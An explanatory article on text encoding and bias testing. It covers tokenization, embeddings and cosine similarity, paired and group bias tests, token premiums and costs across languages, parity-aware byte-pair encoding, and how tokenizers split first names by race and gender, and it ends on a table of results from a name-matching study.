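# How text encoding can discriminate, and how bias testing differs for tables, text, images, video and audio

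## How text becomes numbers, and what a bias test measures

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots use language models, as do many tools for translation, search and screening job applications. The model can only compute with numbers, so software first cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. This step, called text encoding, can split some languages and names into many more pieces than others, and the lists of numbers retain patterns from the writing the model learned from, including stereotypes. Bias testing is an attempt to find out whether a system treats groups of people unequally, in its encoding or in its results. Systems that take in tables, images, video or sound can also treat groups unequally, but the tests for them are quite different.

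### From characters to output

A computer represents the words "The professor said that" as 23 characters, including spaces. Each character has a number in the Unicode standard, which covers some 150,000 characters from the world's scripts. A lower-case "a", for example, is number 97. Most language models work on larger units called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single byte. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens by matching it against a vocabulary, a fixed list that developers compile beforehand from a large sample of text. A vocabulary that leans towards English would probably split the example into four tokens, one per word. It would generally split other languages into more tokens per word. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers split into 27 tokens.

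Every token has a number, which is its position in the vocabulary. Suppose the four tokens are numbers 11, 5207, 640 and 95. These numbers are only labels, so token 5207 may be unrelated to token 5208. The model therefore uses each number to look up a row in a large table, which holds one embedding per token. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token inside the model. At this point, "professor" has the same embedding in every sentence that contains it.

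The layers of the network adjust the embeddings to their context. In each layer, the vector for a token takes in information from the tokens before it, so "mouse" gets one vector in a sentence about cheese and another in a sentence about computers. By the last layer, the vector at "that" also reflects the professor. The model uses this vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the textbook gives illustrative values of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". Software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Because of the draw, the same input can produce different answers, which will matter for testing.

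Training sets the numbers in the table and the layers. The model predicts the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that". If the training text repeatedly continues this phrase with "he", the model may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. It would learn this the same way it learns that the square root of 4 is 2, because the training procedure doesn't distinguish biased associations from facts.

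The training text is also an unrepresentative sample of what people write. Authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it. Developers use automatic classifiers to filter out toxic pages, and these classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English, which many Black Americans speak.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

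Since a single embedding is just a row of figures, researchers learn about it by comparing it with others. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For two vectors v and w it is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The upper part, the dot product, multiplies each number in v by the number in the same position in w and adds up the results. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to -1 (opposite directions).

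A very simple kind of embedding, made of word counts, is enough to show the arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear near each other. Two of their columns make a two-dimensional example:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
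| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

For "digital" and "information", the dot product is 5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325 = 5,552,775. The vectors' lengths are almost exactly 1,670 and 3,325, and dividing the dot product by the product of these lengths gives a cosine of 1.00 after rounding. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is only 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860, the lengths are about 442 and 3,325, and the cosine is 0.006. "Information" appears near "computer" about twice as often as "digital" does, so its vector is about twice as long. Dividing by length removes that difference, which would otherwise make common words look similar to almost everything.

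Counts cannot be negative, so the cosine between two vectors of counts cannot be negative either. The embeddings in current models are learned in training. They contain negative numbers and have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, none with a clear meaning of its own. No single dimension stands for gender, so a tester has to infer it, for instance by checking whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". A high cosine shows only that two words appear in similar contexts, as "coffee" and "cup" do, though the two mean different things. A high value for "nurse" and "she" could reflect the proportion of nurses who are women, a prejudice about the profession, or both.

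### Discrimination, and the argument over "bias"

Software discriminates, in the broad sense, when it treats people worse, serves them worse or portrays them in a demeaning way according to a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law or ethics forbids unfair treatment. A system can discriminate without having the attribute on file if it uses a proxy, which is a feature that reveals the attribute, such as a postcode or a first name.

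Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, sort the resulting harms by what happens to people. Allocative harm occurs when a system unequally withholds a job, loan or other opportunity. Their example is content moderation software that removes or penalises posts in African American English more often than other posts, which can shut the writers out of public discussion. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for one group, whose members then have to put in extra effort. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays people badly, for example when a text generator repeats stereotypes or uses the wrong pronoun for a transgender person. This harm is often visible only across many outputs. bidt's *Algorithmische Darstellungsverzerrungen in Medien* (2026) points out that one AI-made picture of a group of young doctors cannot show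 how a program portrays doctors in general. Talat and Blodgett add psychological harm, citing an experiment in which voice assistants misrecognised Black users' speech more often than white users' speech, which left the Black participants more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem.

One kind of harm can turn into another. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, describe a Black delivery rider whose employer's face check failed to recognise him. Poor service from the software turned into a loss of access to his job when it locked him out of his work account.

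European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people who share such an attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American lawyers use the terms disparate treatment and disparate impact, with somewhat different tests. A program that marks down applicants for being women would clearly discriminate directly. One that marks down every gap in employment could discriminate indirectly, since more women than men interrupt their careers to care for children, and the employer would then have to justify the rule.

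Researchers do not agree on what "bias" means. Talat and Blodgett call it an essentially contested concept whose definitions sometimes conflict, and they report that many studies never state or defend the one they use. Most work compares how a system behaves towards different social groups. Some critics think even a good comparison misses the point, because an emotion-recognition system could be equally accurate for everyone and still extend surveillance to people who never agreed to it. As these critics suggest, a bias test cannot settle whether a system should exist, but it can answer narrower questions if the tester states which one.

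On 24 July 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a non-binding white paper on bias in AI by Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß. According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the paper defines bias as unequal and consequently discriminatory treatment of users or companies, and its examples include a hiring system that learned from years in which firms hired far more men than women. Bias can also be a security problem. CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* explains that a face-recognition lock that confuses members of one ethnic group may keep out the rightful user or let in a stranger. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias*, the white paper covers 11 types of bias and 13 techniques for reducing them. It advises organisations to make named staff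 responsible and to keep testing for as long as a system runs.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging banks to test now because retraining a model takes months. A European standard on assessing and treating bias under the Act is also being drafted, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

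### Five choices behind every bias test

The designer of a bias test has to decide what unit to test, how to tell which group it belongs to, which result to measure, what to compare that result with, and how to rule out chance. Published tests differ on all of these, which is one reason two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

The unit tested might be a word's embedding, a sentence, a job application or a person's whole encounter with a product. A test of embeddings can run before any product exists, but it doesn't measure what happens to applicants. Group membership may come from what people state about themselves, from official records, or from a guess based on a name or a face. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and tend to make a real gap look smaller. Artificial test sentences avoid this problem because the tester writes the group into the sentence.

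What to measure depends on the harm. A test of decisions could measure the share of applicants a system shortlists, and a test of service quality could measure the error rate. Portrayal is harder to score. In one method that Talat and Blodgett list, a model completes sentences about different groups, and people then rate how much regard each completion shows for the group.

The comparison also needs a definition of a fair result. In most tests, a fair result is equality between groups. The 2020 benchmark CrowS-Pairs instead presents a model with pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and counts how often the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. The ideal score is 50 percent. For real decisions, equal approval rates and equal error rates are both defensible targets, and a system can meet one while missing the other.

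### Group comparisons and paired tests

A group comparison takes real cases from different groups and compares the results. Suppose a model screens applications from 100 men and 100 women and shortlists 60 of the men and 45 of the women, a gap of 15 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying gaps that fit the data, is 1 to 29 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 40 applicants in each group and the same rates (24 men, 18 women), the interval would run from 7 points in favour of women to 37 in favour of men, and the test could not rule out chance.

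Even the larger sample does not show why the gap exists. The men may have had more years of experience on average. Experience would then be a confound, a factor other than group membership that differs between the groups and could explain the result. Testers can adjust for experience by comparing applicants who have similar amounts of it, but they can adjust only for factors recorded in the data. They also have to decide whether to adjust, because if past discrimination kept women out of the jobs where people gain that experience, adjusting for it removes part of what the test was meant to find.

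A paired test avoids confounds by changing only the signal of group membership in an input and comparing the two results. In 2018, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus to run such tests on programs that score the emotion in a text. A pair might read "This woman feels anxious" and "This man feels anxious", and a fair program should give both the same score. In a hypothetical test of 20 such pairs, the sentence about the woman gets the more negative score 15 times and the sentence about the man 5 times. If changing the word made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. This figure assumes that the pairs are independent, which 20 variations on one template are not. If a model chooses its words by random sampling, the tester must also run each version several times, because chance alone could produce a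 difference within a pair.

The two designs can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a screening model deducts five points from any application with a woman's name, but the women who apply are five points stronger on everything else. A group comparison would show no difference in average scores, while a paired test that swaps the names would reveal the penalty. Now suppose the model ignores names but deducts points for career breaks, which are more common among the women who apply. Swapping the names would change nothing, but women would do worse as a group. Paired tests are therefore closer to the legal question of direct discrimination, and group comparisons are closer to the question of indirect discrimination, though neither can show whether an employer has a good justification.

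Paired tests also need a signal that the tester can change without changing anything else. Swapping "he" and "she" is easy, but a dialect differs in vocabulary, grammar and spelling all at once, and rewriting a text in another dialect may also change its tone or meaning. Translation between languages has the same problem, but it allows a simple comparison at the start of the encoding. The tester can translate a text as faithfully as possible and compare the number of tokens in each language.

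## The cost of tokenization across languages and scripts

Anyone can run that comparison, because counting tokens requires only the tokenizer, not the model. The counts differ a great deal between languages. Part of the difference comes from how computers store letters, before the tokenizer runs.

### How UTF-8 stores letters

A byte is eight binary digits, so it has 256 possible values. Most software stores Unicode characters in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Plain English letters, digits and punctuation marks take one byte each, because the designers of UTF-8 kept it compatible with ASCII, an older American standard. Accented Latin letters take two bytes, as do Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters. Letters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, take three, as do most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. For example, the Devanagari letter र ("r") is stored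 as the bytes 224, 164 and 176.

Some scripts also need several characters for what looks like one on the page. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. The word consists of one consonant and three attached marks, each with its own Unicode number, and takes 12 bytes, compared with three for the English word.

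### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes as its only tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. Suppose a tiny sample contains the English words "no" (4 times), "now" (6 times) and "know" (5 times), and the Swahili word "sasa", which means "now", twice. The vocabulary has room for three merges.

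| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "now" | "know" | "sasa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | n, o, w | k, n, o, w | s, a, s, a |
| 1 | n + o | 15 | no, w | k, no, w | s, a, s, a |
| 2 | no + w | 11 | now | k, now | s, a, s, a |
| 3 | k + now | 5 | now | know | s, a, s, a |

The pair s + a occurs four times, just too few to be chosen for the third merge. "Now" ends up as one token and its translation as four. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. For example, "snow", which is not in the sample, becomes "s" and "now".

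Real vocabularies hold roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, but space is still limited. Common English words become single tokens, while uncommon names and dialect spellings remain split into pieces. If a script is rare in the sample, even its individual letters may remain split into bytes. The Shan word for "you" takes nine tokens in the tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The sample can also contain a lot of junk, some of which can end up in the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues note that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, includes a 32-letter string made of "raw", "download", "clone", "embed", "report" and "print", presumably left over from a website. GPT-2's tokenizer breaks the everyday Arabic word for "why" into single letters.

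### Tokens per word and tokens per translation

Researchers measure this splitting mainly by fertility and token premium. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its translation into a reference language, usually English. A premium of 1.5 means 50 percent more tokens for the same content, and a premium of 1 is called parity.

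Fertility, the number of tokens per word, depends on what counts as a word. Software usually splits text at spaces, but Japanese has no spaces between words, so an entire clause may count as one word. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. GPT-2's tokenizer produced 91 tokens per "word" in Japanese and 1.6 in English, a ratio of 56. Measured per character, the ratio for the same tokenizer was 8.8. On translated sentences, Petrov and colleagues measured a premium of only 3.0. The per-word ratio relies on a unit that written Japanese doesn't mark, and the per-character ratio doesn't account for the fact that a Japanese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

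Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can also mislead in languages that put spaces between words. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, cite a single word in Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Splitting that word into five tokens would give a fertility of 5, which looks very inefficient, but the English sentence needs at least as many tokens.

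Translated texts hold the content constant, so they make the fairer comparison, but a sentence can have several good translations of different lengths. Most studies use FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in 200 languages. It contains many English-centric names, which may bias the comparison in favor of English.

### A bill, a delay and a context limit

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge per token, with a higher price for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Models write one token at a time and can handle only a limited number at once, called the context window. People using a language that needs more tokens for the same content therefore pay more, wait longer and can fit less text in the window.

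*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens for 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. With the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the English text took about 84,000 tokens and the French about 122,000, or 1.45 times as many. In October 2026 this model cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to a price list in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026). Suppose a customer sends the whole collection and asks for a rewritten version of the same length. The speed and context window below are illustrative.

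| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.34 | $0.49 |
| Output | $1.68 | $2.44 |
| Total bill | $2.02 | $2.93 |
| Writing time at 100 tokens per second | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of a 128,000-token window that the input fills | 66% | 95% |

The delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens only when the model generates text. A model can process input tokens largely in parallel. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it, Shan needed nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but took not quite twice as long.

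Long conversations can widen the price gap between languages. Many programs resend the whole history at every turn, and some providers charge a higher rate for long inputs. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for inputs up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 tokens per turn in English and 1.41 times as many in French. The French version crosses the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. The simulation leaves out caching, a discount for text the provider has already processed, which would lower the costs.

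### From the 15-fold gap of 2023 to current models

The most quoted figure in this field is a 15-fold gap in token counts, measured on a tokenizer that OpenAI has since replaced. Petrov and colleagues ran the FLORES-200 sentences through the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared in 2023. Portuguese needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times, Burmese almost 12 times and Shan 15 times. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended earlier work on unequal prices for English and Japanese to 21 more languages. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025), Teklehaymanot and Nejdl used the same tokenizer as Petrov and colleagues and counted an average of 357 tokens per sentence for languages in the Myanmar script and 50 for those in the Latin script.

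Developers have since enlarged tokenizer vocabularies and included more languages. In Chiu's comparison, the ratio per character for Hindi fell from 6.4 with GPT-2 to 1.8 with Google's Gemma 2, and for Thai from 6.9 to 1.5. These figures are better evidence of the trend than of the exact gaps. The Russian ratio for GPT-2, 14.9, looks impossibly high for a script with two bytes per letter, and the samples may have differed in length.

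Serval's counts from September 2026 use translations, and they cover tokenizers in wide use this year. OpenAI's GPT-5 models use the one called o200k.

| Language | o200k (OpenAI) | Gemma 3 (Google) | DeepSeek | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Tekken (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
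| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median premium is between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The typical gap is therefore now about twofold, but a bad match between language and tokenizer can still produce one as large as in 2023. A low premium also doesn't guarantee a low bill. Claude's tokenizer has a smaller French premium than DeepSeek's, but it splits all text into more tokens. The English collection takes 84,000 tokens with Claude and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others, so buyers should compare prices per document.

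Technical text gives similar results. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short lessons on fixing Python programs. With o200k, the average premiums were 1.56 for Bengali, 1.72 for Hindi and 2.37 for Yoruba, a Nigerian language that uses the Latin alphabet with tone marks and dots. With the tokenizers of two older open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, the Bengali premium was about 4.5. A school that runs such a model on its own computers to avoid fees would therefore have to process far more tokens. The Yoruba figure is provisional because no Yoruba speaker validated the machine translations.

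In the audit, the extra tokens needed for Bengali add 7 cents to the cost of a thousand short requests, at $2.50 per million tokens. The loss of context is more noticeable, since a 128,000-token context window holds only as much Bengali as would take 82,000 tokens in English.

The worst cases are scripts that the vocabulary barely covers. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that Amharic used 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with o200k, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's newer Gemma 4. For N'Ko, a West African script, the ratio was nearly 9 with most tokenizers. Because these ratios are per word, they only approximate how many more tokens the same content needs, but this doesn't affect comparisons between tokenizers for the same language.

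### What causes the premiums

The simplest explanation for the differences in token counts is that English dominates the sample from which the tokenizer learns, but this cannot be the only cause. Arnett and colleagues removed the competition between languages by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language. They covered 97 languages and gave each one 300 megabytes of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes. Token counts for the same content still varied widely between languages.

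They then looked for features associated with high counts. The best predictor was how much the training text overlapped with the test text, which accounted for 24 percent of the variation. The length of the tokens in use accounted for 17 percent, and the share of spaces in the text for 16 percent. Some of the variation was shared among the three features, so together they accounted for only 30 percent.

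The best predictor of the premiums turned out not to cause them. Retraining tokenizers for seven badly affected languages on text with matching content hardly changed the premiums. Giving each language its own vocabulary size did help, since some languages need a larger vocabulary than others to reach the same compression. Allowing merges across spaces also helped. Tokenizers normally split text at spaces first, which sets a minimum of one token per word and penalises languages that use many short words.

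Each language's share of the training sample still matters when languages share one vocabulary, as they do in commercial models. Serval trained small French-English tokenizers that differed only in the proportion of French. The premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with a quarter French, and adding more French reduced it little further.

Some of the premium comes from the text itself. The French translations are 18 percent longer than the English originals, and o200k uses 15 percent more tokens per character for French. Multiplying the two gives the total:

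1.18 × 1.15 = 1.36

A better vocabulary could reduce the second factor but not the first, although it could offset long text with longer tokens.

### Whether premiums lower accuracy

Heavy splitting might also make a model less accurate, because it has to combine more fragments to represent the same word. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Token Tax*, using a multiple-choice test in 16 African languages. For each combination of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility (tokens per word). All 50 lines slope downwards, but only 24 of the slopes are statistically significant, and 12 remain so after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word is associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

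Training data is a confound. If there is little text in a language, the tokenizer learns few merges for it and the model also learns less of the language. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the two effects. Chiu tried to, using seven models and 11 languages, and found that the share of words kept as single tokens predicted scores on a multilingual exam, even after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. That number is only a rough stand-in for training data, which most developers don't disclose.

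Somide found no relationship between how heavily a language is split and GPT-4o's score across 15 African languages, with a correlation of 0.04. GPT-4o scored 59 percent in Amharic, which o200k splits heavily, and 37 percent in Wolof, which it splits much less. This contradicts the results of Lundin and colleagues less than it seems to, because their slope for GPT-4o is significant in only one of the five subjects, and in none after the correction.

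The effect may also depend on the task. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, compared two measures. Tokenization parity is the token premium under another name. Information parity measures how well a model predicts the same content in two languages:

information parity = −log P(English text) / −log P(translation)

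P is the probability that the model assigns to the text, and a higher value means the model predicts the translation better. Token counts predicted performance better when a model had to find the exact words in a passage that answered a question, while information parity predicted it better when the model had to identify a text's topic. In the third task, telling dialects apart, two of the three models did better where the tokenizer split text more, possibly because small fragments preserve differences in spelling.

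*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing models trained with an ordinary tokenizer to models trained with one designed to treat languages more equally. The models performed about equally well on 12 multilingual benchmarks, so the case that premiums raise costs is much stronger than the case that they lower accuracy.

### Parity-aware encoding and byte-level models

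The fairer tokenizer changes one rule of byte-pair encoding, the choice of the next merge. Ordinary byte-pair encoding looks for merges that compress the whole sample as much as possible. The parity-aware version tries to maximise the compression of whichever language has the worst. It repeats four steps until the vocabulary is full:

1. Cut a small collection of translated texts with the merges learned so far.
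2. Find the language that needs the most tokens for the same content.
3. Count neighbouring pairs in that language's part of the training sample only, and merge the most frequent one.
4. Apply the new merge to the texts in every language.

In the example from earlier, "now" starts with three tokens and "sasa" with four, so Swahili gets the first merge. Joining s + a turns "sasa" into two tokens. "Now" then has more tokens, so English gets the second merge, n + o, which leaves "now" with two tokens as well. After two merges, ordinary byte-pair encoding would have left "now" with one token and "sasa" with four. But the 17 words of the sample take 35 tokens in total instead of 28.

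Removing English tokens from a large vocabulary lengthens English text much less, because the last tokens added for English are rare words. Petrov and colleagues calculated that tokenized English text would be only 10 percent longer with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary. Foroutan and colleagues report that their method reduced inequality between languages by up to 89 percent, with a negligible effect on overall compression. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is 0 when all values are equal.

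The method needs language labels for the training text and, in its standard form, a small set of translations. It can also keep selecting a language that has little left to compress, so one variant limits how often the same language can be selected within a window of recent merges. The larger obstacle is that a model depends on its tokenizer, so a developer who replaces the tokenizer has to retrain at least the embeddings. Partial fixes achieve less. When Serval added about 24,000 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

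Byte-level models take the 256 possible byte values as input instead of using a learned vocabulary. Languages then no longer compete for places in the vocabulary, but the inequalities of UTF-8 remain. For ByT5, a byte-level model from Google, Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 0.93 for Chinese, 1.60 for Arabic, 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. The gap between the shortest and longest languages is more than fourfold. Text in every language also gets longer. Current tokenizers fit four to five English characters into a token, so a byte-level model processes four to five times as many units for English. Arnett and colleagues describe two compromises from 2024. MYTE gives short codes to meaningful parts of words, but needs a list of these parts in advance. MAGNET trains a separate component for each script to group the bytes before the main model processes them.

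A provider could also keep the model unchanged and calculate bills with a fairer tokenizer. Petrov and colleagues note that this would correct the price, but speakers of languages that the model's tokenizer splits into too many tokens would still wait longer and run out of context sooner.

### Whether a higher price is discrimination

A provider can object that it charges everyone the same price per token, and that Khmer text costs more because its longer token sequences require more computing. The premiums also don't consistently match social disadvantage. French speakers face a premium of 31 to 58 percent, while Chinese is slightly cheaper than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer.

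Equal treatment per token would be a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination, but a weaker one against a claim of indirect discrimination, because language is a close proxy for ethnic and national origin. The postage comparison also leaves out that the provider, or the developer whose model it sells, chose the vocabulary that splits some languages into more tokens. Amharic's ratio fell from 7.4 to 2.5 between two commercial tokenizers, which suggests that much of the extra cost is avoidable.

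Even so, a premium measures how a tokenizer handles a text, and doesn't by itself show discrimination against people. People with free or flat-rate accounts don't pay per token, though they may reach a usage limit sooner. A company that pays per token might absorb the extra cost, pass it on to customers, or decide not to offer a service in Amharic, which would probably do the most harm. To make a case for discrimination, a tester would have to show that speakers of a language got more expensive, slower or worse service. The provider would then have to explain why it could not have used a fairer vocabulary.

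## How tokenizers split names and dialects within one language

Token counts also differ between people who write the same language. Many tokenizers have a single token for the name Emily but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". Both names use one-byte letters and sound the same, so neither translation nor UTF-8 can explain the difference. Byte-pair encoding merged all the letters of Emily because that spelling is common in the sample text, and it reached its vocabulary limit before it could do the same for Emilee. The extra token costs almost nothing, but the split would matter much more if it also made the model treat Emilee differently.

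### Which first names have their own token

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked up 497,583 first names in 12 tokenizers. Their main source was Florida's voter register, which records race and gender. Only 23,095 names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. DeepSeek-V3.2 has single tokens for 4,998 names, GPT-5 for 13,575 and the multilingual model Aya Expanse for 20,020. Some models share a tokenizer, so the 12 contain only eight distinct patterns.

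To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei kept 7,469 names. Each is shared by at least 100 voters, and at least 70 percent of the voters with that name belong to one racial or ethnic group and one gender. The table gives the share of these names that at least one tokenizer encodes as a single token.

| Group in which the name is common | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
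| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

In all 12 tokenizers, men's names are single tokens more often than women's, and White names more often than Black or Hispanic ones.

Short names and common names are more likely to be a single token, and the groups' names differ in both length and frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. The last column converts each ratio into the probability that a name is a single token when the name used for comparison has a 50 percent chance.

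| Comparison | Odds ratio | Chance instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| More common by one standard deviation | 2.94 | 75% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.51 | 34% |
| Man's name rather than woman's | 3.36 | 77% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than White | 1.55 | 61% |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.47 | 32% |
| Black rather than White | 0.42 | 30% |

The algorithm only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the remaining group differences don't mean that it responds to race or gender. The regression adjusts for how many Florida voters have a name, not for how often the name appears in the text that tokenizers learn from. Books and websites may well over-represent White men compared with the voter register. The count of single-token names is also generous, because a name qualifies if any of eight variants, with different capitals and with or without a space in front, is one token.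 This probably favours names that are also ordinary words, such as Mark and Grant. If only the capitalised form after a space counts, GPT-5's total falls from 13,575 to 6,769.

### Nichelle and Nancy

A name's token count correlates with social group, so a model that treats Nichelle differently from Nancy could be reacting to either. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the two effects. They further trained BERT, a model Google released in 2018, on Social IQa. This is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which the person's name should not affect the answer.

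An and Rudinger generated millions of versions of the questions with different names and wrong answers. For each name, they measured how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. When the name was Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a list of 736 rates that served as a rough profile of the model's associations with it.

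They then sorted 686 names by race or ethnicity, gender and token count, with up to 30 names per group. For any two groups, they checked whether a name's profile was closer to its own group's average or the other's. If BERT treated the groups alike, this method would assign names correctly about half the time. For most pairs of groups, it was right almost every time. It perfectly separated the single-token names of Black women from those of White women, so race mattered even when token count was the same. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different token counts. One exception was that it could not separate the single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women.

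The result for race is more convincing than the one for token count. Single-token names are more common in training text, and the groups were not balanced for that, so BERT's token-count result may reflect how familiar the names were instead of how they were split. Distinct profiles also don't show which group the model treated worse. The separation was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from 2019. Their tokenizers split Nancy into "N" and "ancy", so a list of names balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

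An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences. They added copies of the Social IQa training questions, with names spread evenly across all the groups, and trained BERT on the enlarged set. This had little effect, which suggests the model learned most of its associations in its original training on general text.

### Matched names and the adjective test

Nayeem and Rafiei's method, NameTrace, goes further by matching names on how common they are. They formed 200 pairs, 25 for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. One name in each pair is a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, and the other takes two or three tokens in all three. The two names belong to the same group and are similar in length, in how many Florida voters have them and in how strongly they indicate the group. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half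 to test it.

The model reads about a candidate for a fellowship, job, medical examination or loan. The text is the same for both names and ends with "In one adjective," followed by the name and "seems". NameTrace doesn't wait for the answer. It takes the vector from a layer partway through the network and converts it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. The score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

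score = Σ P(adjective) × weight(adjective)

The weights come from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Suppose the model gives these three adjectives probabilities of 10, 20 and 5 percent after the single-token name, and 8, 20 and 6 percent after the split name. The scores are 0.53 and 0.40, a gap of 0.13. For the medical case the signs are reversed, so "worried" counts as positive and "healthy" as negative, and a higher score means greater concern about the patient.

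The table shows the average gap in the test pairs. A positive number means a higher score for the single-token name.

| | Fellowship | Hiring | Medical concern | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average of the three | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
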